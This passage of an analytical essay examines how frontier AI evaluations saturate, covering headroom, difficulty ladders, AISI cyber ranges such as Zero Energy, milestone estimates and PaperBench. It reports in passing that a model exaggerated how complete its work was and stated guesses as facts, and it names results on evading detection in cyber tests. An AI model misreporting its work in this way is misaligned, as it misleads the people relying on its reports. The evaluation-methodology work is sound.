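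By September, Anthropic had stopped running the automated research tests because recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many of them, according to the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Under its policy, a model reaches the AI research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. Anthropic's main evidence on replacement came from its staff, who used Mythos 5.1 daily and found that it often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was, and kept trying things that were not working.

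As supporting evidence, Mythos 5.1 scored below the 85% mark on CoBench. But it also scored slightly below an older model, Claude Opus 5, although staff had the impression that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. It may have scored lower because it cut its investigations short. A test that may rank two models in the wrong order can still show that both are far from a threshold, but it becomes unreliable as they get close.

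Anthropic measures acceleration with a capability index that combines many benchmarks using item response theory. The index has no maximum score, but it can still saturate because its range is limited by the benchmarks that go into it. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0, which extends 7.0 points above the estimate but only 3.8 below it. One would expect this asymmetry if the index contains many benchmarks that are too easy for the model and few that are too hard, although Anthropic does not give that explanation.

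METR assessed the same model, Mythos 5.1, for Anthropic over ten working days. The model did impressively on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where progress is easy to measure, but remained below expert level on open-ended research and on judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. In place of the saturated tests, METR looked for kinds of work that those tests had left out.

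Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it did not think the model had met the AI research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). One day later, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it observes.

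The blogger Zvi argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 had already crossed the threshold of a twofold speed-up in AI progress. The estimated speed-up was 1.88-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repetitions of the calculation gave a value of 2 or more. Zvi's argument is a valid objection to ruling out a crossing, because that would require an interval entirely below 2. It doesn't establish that the model crossed the threshold, because the central estimate is below 2 and Anthropic counts only acceleration due to AI, while some of the speed-up may come from higher spending. But other evidence supported Zvi's view. Shortly before the release, METR had estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, as Zvi describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

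Models are also nearing the top of harder tests. According to METR's notes on Mythos 5.2, quoted by Zvi, the model solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks that each represent about a month of unpublished academic work. It also nearly saturated a long task on which earlier models had managed between half and three quarters. In cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. It scored 39% on a version from June to August 2026, as noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports. The newer material thus restored most of the test's range for now, perhaps partly because the model was less likely to have seen it in training.

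In biology, Anthropic has stopped trying to rule out that its strongest models have reached its lower weapons threshold, and treats them as having reached it. For the higher threshold, it turned to human judges. Anthropic described its June 2026 verdict on Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. The higher threshold is defined by the ability to stand in for a world-leading expert, so it lies at the top of the scale, and the ratings have no headroom above it. The ratings are also noisy. Two chemists thought Mythos 5.1 was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

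For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of people work with the model on research plans, which independent graders then scored. No plan so far has received more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which leaves a good deal of room for higher scores. The graders also estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for plans made with Claude Opus 5.5. Zvi agrees that the model is below the threshold, but asks what higher number would have changed the verdict. Stein-Perlman asked the same question in 2025, and it remains open after these newer tests.

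### The gap between tests and work

Developers turned to evidence from everyday work because a model can do very well on tests and much less well in a job. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on this. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gave a first set of measurements from inside the company, and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* followed in November. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

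The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those for launching them and 25% of those for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A threshold such as "able to replace all research staff" depends on the worst of these figures, because a model that cannot do an essential part of the job cannot replace the staff. A model's average score can therefore approach the top of a test while the model is still well short of the threshold.

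In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam compares such figures with benchmarks. Naam calculates that AI models reach an 80% success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long). Naam concludes that the benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.

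Part of this gap comes from a difference in units. METR measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the task's field may be up to ten times as fast. At an AI company, the people used for comparison are usually such experts. Naam acknowledges this, and a full tenfold correction would leave gaps of only 3.3 and 4.1. Naam also extrapolates the benchmark figures from a general capability index, using the rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon.

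The workplace figures can also misrepresent what agents can do. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the agents' tools break, so Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this. If researchers delegate harder work as models improve, the success rate understates progress. It can also overstate progress, and OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise since March may reflect changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Some tasks counted as successes also involved human help. In the data up to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes.

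Naam's choice of an 80% success rate also matters a great deal. If we treat OpenAI's two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale) and draw the Rasch curve through the two success rates, we get these rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Length of task at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

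At 50% success, the horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. At 80% it hardly moved, because agents improved much more on long tasks than this curve implies they did on short ones. The 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks far shorter than those in either group, so the 50% figures are more reliable. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that estimate refers to a 50% success rate, the gap at that rate is about 14- to 18-fold rather than 33-fold. A five-month doubling time is still longer than the 3.6 months measured on benchmarks, so Naam may well be right that the gap is growing.

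Other evidence suggests that the gap involves judgement as well as units. In an experiment described in Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' attempts. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but soon abandoned them on the basis of poor data, and they answered criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. This resembles the weakness in judgement that METR found in Mythos 5.1. Automated tests do little to expose it, because a computer can only grade work that has a clear measure of success.

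### How the gap shrinks headroom

A developer that cares about real work has to allow for this gap when it places a threshold on a test. Suppose it wants stronger safeguards once a model can do research tasks that take its own experts 40 hours. If a model's horizon on the test is *g* times its horizon at work, then a model at the threshold will have a test horizon of *g* × 40 hours. The threshold moves up the test's scale by that factor, while the top of the test stays where it was:

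headroom in doublings = log₂(top / threshold) − log₂ *g*

For a test with a usable top of 160 hours, the result depends heavily on *g*:

| Gap *g* | Threshold's place on the test | Headroom in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 hours | 2.0 |
| 3.3 (Naam's OpenAI figure after a tenfold correction) | 132 hours | 0.3 |
| 10 | 400 hours | −1.3 |
| 33 (Naam's OpenAI figure uncorrected) | 1,320 hours | −3.0 |

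The tenfold correction is appropriate only if the threshold, like the test, is measured in the working time of a generally skilled person. In this example the threshold is measured in experts' hours, so the gap should be counted in full, without the correction. A developer that overlooks this difference in units could believe it has two doublings of headroom when it has none.

A developer that allows for the gap still does not know its size. Between a *g* of 3.3 and a *g* of 33, the threshold moves by 3.3 doublings, which is more than the headroom the test seemed to have. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a year of progress. The safest response is to use the lowest plausible value of *g*, which puts the threshold low on the scale. This triggers safeguards early rather than late, but it also causes false alarms. OpenAI followed this logic with GPT-5.3-Codex, as did Anthropic with its lower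 weapons threshold.

Negative headroom means that the test ends below the threshold. Such a test can still support a rule-out while models fail its hardest tasks, since a model that cannot do those could not do harder ones either. Once models solve them, the test can no longer support a rule-out, even though the models may still be far below the threshold. The developer then has to rely on surveys, expert ratings and its own impressions. With a gap of 33, this period would last about eleven months at the benchmark pace. Anthropic was in a similar position with AI research. Its automated tests no longer supported a rule-out in February 2026, and it declared the threshold met nine months later.

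## Difficulty ladders

A developer that is unsure where a risk threshold falls on its test can keep some headroom by using a difficulty ladder that includes tasks above every point where the threshold could plausibly fall. How much headroom the ladder provides depends on how its builders measured difficulty and how far apart they placed the levels.

### Building a ladder

Evaluators first need a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the models they are going to test. If they build the top level from tasks that the best current model fails, the model may have failed some of them by chance. Suppose a model tries 100 equally difficult tasks once each, with a 50% chance of solving each. It fails about 50, and these become the top level, where its score starts at 0%. If it tries those 50 tasks again, it will solve about 25, so its score rises to about 50% although neither the model nor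 the tasks have changed. Choosing tasks this way also puts faulty tasks in the top level, because models fail those too.

The levels then need suitable spacing. The table shows the Rasch formula's results for a model whose ability is halfway between two neighbouring levels, each with ten tasks.

| Distance between levels | Expected score, lower level | Expected score, upper level | Standard error of ability |
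|---|---|---|---|
| 2 logits | 73% | 27% | 0.5 logits |
| 4 logits | 88% | 12% | 0.7 logits |
| 6 logits | 95% | 5% | 1.1 logits |
| 8 logits | 98% | 2% | 1.7 logits |

If the two levels are 8 logits apart, a model midway between them has a 70% chance of solving all ten tasks at the lower level and none at the upper one. Many models of quite different ability would get the same result. If the first of five successive models is 2 logits above the lower level, and each later model is 2 logits more able than the last, they would solve about 0, 0, 1, 5 and 9 of the ten upper tasks. A gain of 4 logits adds about one solved task between the first and third models, but about eight between the third and fifth. The jump is sharper on tasks with high discrimination (*a*). If *a* is 3, a gain of 2 logits can take the score from 5% to 95% in one release.

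The first level above the threshold should be within about one logit of it, because a model at the threshold could also fail ten out of ten much harder tasks. Further levels could follow every 2 logits, so a ladder with levels at the threshold and at 1, 3 and 5 logits above it would have 5 logits of headroom. By Liu and colleagues' estimated conversion, that is about six doublings of task length, or 21 months of progress if task length doubles every 3.6 months. Until a model begins to solve the upper levels, their spacing has to be based on some other measure of difficulty.

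### Four measures of difficulty

The cheapest measure is expert judgement, which works even for tasks that nobody has timed. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, used predicted difficulty to sort the 226 challenges in its FrontierCyber benchmark. The challenges involve real software and devices, with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models:

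| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | unknown |

If the predictions were right, scores would fall from each level to the next. But GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Some of this may be chance, but a developer that counted Medium and Hard as separate levels of headroom would probably be counting the same level twice.

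Hacking competitions offer a more objective measure, the time that the fastest team took to solve each challenge. Cybench, a 2024 benchmark of 40 challenges from four competitions, uses this first solve time, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without hints, the models in the original study solved no challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

First solve times depend heavily on who took part. If each team's solving time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 hours, the fastest of ten teams needs one hour on average, and the fastest of a hundred needs six minutes. The same challenge would therefore be placed at different levels depending on the size of the competition. First solve times also include time teams spend on other challenges, which makes some easy tasks look hard. They cannot exceed the length of the contest, so a two-day contest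 limits the top of the ladder to two days. Competitors often publish their solutions afterwards, and a model trained on them may solve a hard challenge from memory.

Designers can also measure a task's difficulty by counting its steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones, which can be used to give partial credit. This measure treats all steps as equally hard. If a model completed each of the 32 steps independently and with equal reliability, raising that reliability from 87% to 98% would raise its share of completed runs from 1% to 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty, and one hard step can stop a model that could complete all the others. The count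 also covers only the route that the designers planned.

The fourth measure is the strength of the defences. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes two simulated networks, one modelled on a technology company with about 20 machines. An AI agent that faced no opposition took over both. Adding defences makes such a test harder without making it longer, and brings it closer to thresholds that mention hardened targets. But defences are a list of features rather than a quantity, so nobody can predict how many logits of difficulty a given feature adds. One mistake in the setup can also cancel several defences.

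### AISI's short tasks

AISI has used all of these measures except first solve times. It began testing cyber capabilities in 2023 with simple questioning of chatbots, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, and later to simulated networks called cyber ranges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute at first adapted public challenges. These were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and rarely represented defenders monitoring a network.

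The lower part of the ladder has 95 short tasks in four tiers, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI labels its levels technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks in early 2024. The Decoder reports that every leading model has solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026.

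No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level. In a comparison soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 68.6%, GPT-5.4 in 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 48.6%. The top two scores are too close to rank, but the four span about one logit, so the expert tier could still separate stronger models from weaker ones.

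Ranked by working time, tasks of the same kind already had no headroom left. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute timed human experts on over a third of its short tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. The longest takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Yet GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-level tasks. The tasks it failed most often were apparently not the longest ones, so the top of this ladder would depend on whether tasks are ranked by expert rating or working time.

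For its measurements by working time, AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, success rates were too high for the calculation to work. Such a limit keeps models comparable over time, but it adds no headroom, because a model's failures under a tight limit cannot rule out that it has the capability. GPT-5.5 solved the sixth long task on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

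### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. The network is small and weakly defended, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish.

A second range, Cooling Tower, concerns operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete it because it got stuck in the sections on ordinary office computers, so the failure gave little information about the skill the range was meant to test. The newer version of the model completed the range the following month.

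AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the best models. It then built a series of harder ranges, the hardest of which is Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results in the last three rows of this table.

| Range | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10, with 22 of 32 steps on average |
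| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs give only a rough success rate. Three completions out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives two completions for GPT-5.5 instead of AISI's later figure of three, but the difference hardly matters at this precision. The models were still making progress when they reached their budget of 100 million tokens, so the incomplete runs do not show the limit of what they could do.

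Zero Energy is a cyber range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its security design. Constantin (2026) explains in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that earlier ranges contained a weak path planted for models to find, but Zero Energy has none. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without human help. Constantin adds that the range took five months to design, build and secure.

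Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. Both Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it.

Some test conditions made this easier than the design intended. A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's description of this as "assumed compromise". Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. AISI had switched off one group of Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September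 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

The lack of internet access could also have held the models back, and AISI thinks that better scaffolding, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the results. It calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards against misuse. This is the right choice for a capability test, but it means the results do not show what the public versions would do.

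The setup error matters most for Zero Energy's place on the ladder. AISI meant to test whether a model could get in from outside and then take control, but the runs tested only whether it could take control. The level the models passed is therefore easier than the one AISI designed, by an unknown amount. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity, failed every attempt at this easier version.

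GPT-6 Astra completed 11 of 11 runs on this network, so its success rate there is at least 76% with 95% confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 of 12, which raises the lower bound to 78%. These 23 runs provide little evidence about how either model would perform on a different network. A jump from completing no runs to completing every run within a single generation is expected when a level consists of one task, since every run has the same obstacles and a model that can overcome them once can usually do so again. Several different networks of similar difficulty would probably have produced some scores in between.

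Completion rates no longer distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost do. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI can keep measuring improvement this way, but the extra range does not count as headroom because, as with Mythos Preview's research speedups, nobody has said which time or cost would correspond to a risk threshold.

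### The cyber benchmarks of mid-2026

Commercial testers ran out of hard tasks at about the same time. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that its agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025, Armadin considered those benchmarks "totally saturated". Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that Irregular released a new benchmark in late June 2026 that tests, for example, whether models can reach a restricted network, and that Wiz and Vals AI were developing similar ones. US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing frontier models.

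Some newer tests also saturated quickly. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that the British and American institutes used ExploitBench in July to compare the Chinese model Kimi K3 with others. GPT-6 Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench. According to noze, the same model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test. That score is in the range where a test is most informative.

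GPT-6 Astra's results on Irregular's three suites show the same pattern. The Atomic Challenges are short, well-defined tasks, and Astra succeeds on every attempt in two of the three categories. GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94% and 85% in those categories, which left little room to measure improvement. On CyScenarioBench, which has ten long attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. On FrontierCyber as a whole, it rose from 15% to 38%.

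Scores hardly changed on the third category of short tasks, evasion, which presumably means avoiding detection. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52%. Using a ladder means assuming that a better model is better at everything on it, so that one number can describe both the model and the tasks. But GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting weaknesses and hardly better at evasion. A ladder that mixes the two kinds of task will give a misleading measure of how much a model has improved.

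### FrontierMath's four tiers

Mathematics is a useful comparison because its answers are easy to check and a setup error cannot give the solver a head start. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, has four tiers of problems, based on expert judgement. The first three range from hard undergraduate problems to problems suited to an early-career researcher. Tier 4 has about 50 problems, which professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote as short research projects.

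When Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. Epoch AI added Tier 4, a new top level, in mid-2025. Little more than a year later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it scored 98% on Tier 4, which leaves about one problem unsolved. The lower tiers cannot extend the scale beyond this. Experts made the Tier 4 problems as hard as they could while keeping the answers known and checkable, so a harder level in mathematics may require open-ended tasks, in the form of problems that nobody has solved.

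### How many levels were above the threshold

No developer has tied a risk threshold to FrontierMath. If a developer had set one at Tier 3, Tier 4 would have been the only level above it, and Tier 4 no longer provides headroom.

The headroom in AISI's ladder depends on which risk threshold one uses. In the safety case by Goemans and colleagues, the concern was an AI system that lifts a technical non-expert to the level of an apprentice. Five of the levels described here are above apprentice tasks: practitioner tasks, expert tasks, The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy. Models took about 19 months to get from their first successes on expert tasks to complete success on Zero Energy. The first year of that passed before a model finished The Last Ones. Cooling Tower, though nominally a separate level, added only one month, and Zero Energy added about six more.

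OpenAI's Critical threshold is much higher, since it concerns hardened targets. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are below it because they are weakly defended. Zero Energy is roughly at the threshold, and AISI said the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The ladder therefore had no level clearly above Critical, so AISI could use it to help establish that the models had reached the threshold, but not to measure how far past it they were. However, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, though he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks.

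FrontierCyber may have one unsolved level left. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the Elite challenges, and Irregular found that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. If the Elite challenges represent the hardened systems in OpenAI's definition of Critical, they are at the threshold and the ladder has no headroom above it. If Astra's rating means that the threshold is lower, the Elite level is above it. In either case, scores of zero don't show how far models are from solving the Elite challenges.

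AISI plans to add stronger isolation to Zero Energy and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. It has also said it will build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response to attacks. Models would then need to evade defenders, and GPT-6 Astra was no better at evasion than its predecessor. Such a range might therefore stay difficult for longer than Zero Energy, unless the next generation of models improves at evasion as quickly as Astra improved at other skills.

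## Partial credit and milestones

Completion rates on Zero Energy gave no advance sign that models were close to solving it. Partial credit can provide one. Evaluators divide a long task into separately checkable parts, grade each part, and combine the grades into one number. Averaging the grades shows how much of the task a model completes. Multiplying the success rates for the parts estimates how likely the model is to complete the whole task.

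### Estimating success at tasks no model has completed

Google DeepMind used multiplication in its dangerous capability evaluations of 2024, because it wanted success rates for tasks that its agents had never completed. It split each task into a fixed sequence of milestones. Evaluators then started the agent at each milestone in turn, as if it had already passed the earlier ones, and ran it several times from there. The estimate for the whole task is the product of the success rates:

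*P*(task) = *P*(milestone 1) × *P*(milestone 2, given 1) × … × *P*(milestone *n*, given *n* − 1)

Estimating an agent's success rate on a task from its success rates on the milestones can save a great deal of testing. Suppose a task has ten milestones and the agent passes each half the time, and so completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. If evaluators test each milestone 100 times, their estimate of the completion rate will typically be off by about a third. They would need roughly 10,000 attempts at the whole task to be as precise.

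On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at every milestone. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, DeepMind put the chance of completing the task in one attempt below 1 in 2,700. Forty failures at the whole task would have supported an upper limit of only about 1 in 11. The remaining factor of more than 200 comes from multiplying probabilities across the milestones, so it depends on the assumptions behind that multiplication.

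Multiplying milestone success rates to estimate success on the whole task assumes, among other things, that no hidden factor links success at one milestone to success at the next. Suppose an agent happens to pick an approach that gets it through both milestones of a two-part task in one attempt out of ten, and otherwise passes neither. Evaluators who test the milestones separately will measure 10% for each and multiply to get 1%, but the true rate is 10%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that if failures can depend on each other in any way, testing the parts gives no more assurance than testing the whole.

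The method also assumes that there is only one route through a task. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked this on ten tasks, mostly from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. The tasks were highly sequential, which should have suited the method. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times. When an agent had to pass every milestone to succeed, only one of the ten true success rates fell outside its estimated 97.5% interval. Seven fell outside when only the final answer counted, and the estimates were consistently too low.

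Agents find other routes on security tests too. GPT-5.2-Codex was the first model to solve Leaked Token, one of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, and OpenAI reports that it used an unintended attack path. An estimate based on milestones along the intended path could have put its chance of success near zero. That would make the model look less capable than it is, which is the dangerous kind of error when a test is used to rule out a capability.

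When an agent could not complete a task even with milestones, DeepMind brought in human experts. At each step the model generated several possible next actions, and evaluators ranked them by the probability the model assigned to them. The expert chose the first one that would make progress. Choosing the action in place *i* counts as a success rate of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third, and evaluators multiply these rates over all steps. Højmark and colleagues found that the results had little relation to true success rates and were again too low. Low estimates are hard to avoid with this formula, because a model whose top-ranked action was right at all ten steps of a task would get an estimate of 1 in 1,024, even if it could complete the task alone every time.

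### Ten steps and two scores

Averaging does not require estimating the chance of completion, but the average is easy to mistake for such an estimate. The table assumes a task of ten independent, equally hard steps. The model can attempt every step even if it fails an earlier one, except in the third column, where the first failure ends the attempt.

| Success rate per step | Average share of steps completed | Average share if the first failure ends the attempt | Whole task completed |
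|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 36% | 11% |
| 95% | 95% | 76% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

On a task with ten independent steps, partial credit rises by 30 points as a model's success rate per step improves from 50% to 80%, but the completion rate stays low enough that ten attempts might well produce no success. However, a model that averages 95% partial credit still fails to complete the task four times in ten.

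A record of which steps succeeded is at least as informative as the final result, because it also shows whether the whole task succeeded. When the success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, completion rises by 30 points and the average share of steps completed by only 4, but the average also varies less between attempts. At 95% per step, the average typically varies by 7 points and completion by 49, so the two changes are about equally easy to detect. The step record provides about 100 times as much Fisher information per attempt as the final result at 50% per step, 3.3 times as much at 80%, 1.3 times at 95% and 1.05 times at 99%.

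We can use this to calculate how much range partial credit adds. Suppose evaluators run the task ten times and accept a standard error of one logit. If they record only completions, they can measure models with per-step success rates from about 60% to 98.9%. If they record every step, the range is from 1% to 99.0%. On the logit scale, partial credit extends the test downwards by 5.0 logits and upwards by 0.05. To measure beyond full completion, evaluators need harder tasks or scores with no fixed maximum.

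If the risk threshold is full completion, nearly all of the added range is below the threshold and none of it is headroom. The added range still provides early warning. Suppose the threshold is completing the task half the time, which requires a 93% success rate on each step. A model that succeeds on 50% of steps is 2.6 logits short of that. By Liu and colleagues' conversion and a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would take about 11 months to close the gap. A developer that waited until models completed one attempt in ten would have about five months of warning.

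Partial credit creates headroom only if full completion is above the threshold. A developer might decide that a model is dangerous once it can do a fifth of the steps, because a skilled attacker could do the others. If evaluators recorded only completions, they could not begin to tell models apart until 1.8 logits above that threshold, but counting steps lets them compare models within that range.

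### PaperBench

Many tasks do not divide into a single sequence of steps, so designers often use a rubric, which is a list of weighted requirements. The best-known example in AI research is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI. An agent receives one of 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference and has to replicate the paper's results without the original code. Evaluators then run the agent's code on a fresh machine, so that the agent cannot earn credit for results it merely wrote into a file.

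Each rubric is a tree, with the replication of the whole paper at the top, the paper's main results as branches, and requirements that a grader can mark as pass or fail at the ends of the branches. The 20 papers have 8,316 of these requirements in total. The designers kept dividing until an expert could check each requirement in under 15 minutes. They wrote every rubric with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. Each requirement concerns whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper. The score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores below it.

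For example, suppose that a paper's main result counts for two thirds of the score and a side result for one third. Each result is graded on writing correct code (weight 1), running it (weight 1) and matching the paper's numbers (weight 2). An agent writes and runs the code for the main result but gets the wrong numbers, which earns 50%. For the side result it only writes the code, which earns 25%. Its total score is ⅔ × 50% + ⅓ × 25% ≈ 42%, even though it has replicated neither result.

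In the main experiment, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 reached 24.4% with scaffolding that stopped it from finishing early, and 43.4% on a version that grades only the code. On three of the papers, machine learning PhDs and PhD students scored 41.4% after 48 hours, taking the best of three attempts at each paper, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 was ahead in the early hours, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. Much of the credit in a rubric may come from work that a model can do quickly, so early scores are a poor guide to how far it will get.

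The highest achievable score on this scale is also uncertain. Starace and colleagues do not expect even the original authors' code to score 100%, because that code is often incomplete or contains bugs. An evaluator therefore cannot count the whole gap between the best model's score and 100% as headroom.

OpenAI used ten of the PaperBench papers in December 2025 as part of its case that GPT-5.2-Codex was below the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which it defines as the level of a good mid-career research engineer. The model scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model. For GPT-5.5 in 2026, OpenAI listed four tests in this category, and PaperBench was no longer among them.

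*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu et al., October 2026) extended the idea to other sciences. In its 93 tasks, agents try to reproduce results in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics with the software that researchers in those fields use. A task counts as fully reproduced if its rubric score is above 90%. The best of ten agents, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 59% but fully reproduced only 13 tasks. Four other agents fully reproduced seven tasks each, but their average scores ranged from 41% to 53%, so partial credit showed differences between them that the stricter measure did not.

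Seventy-one of the tasks were not fully reproduced by any agent. An expert had completed each of them in the same software environment before it was added to the benchmark, so they are better evidence of headroom than the unsolved tasks in *CWE-bench*.

### Uneven steps, weights and graders

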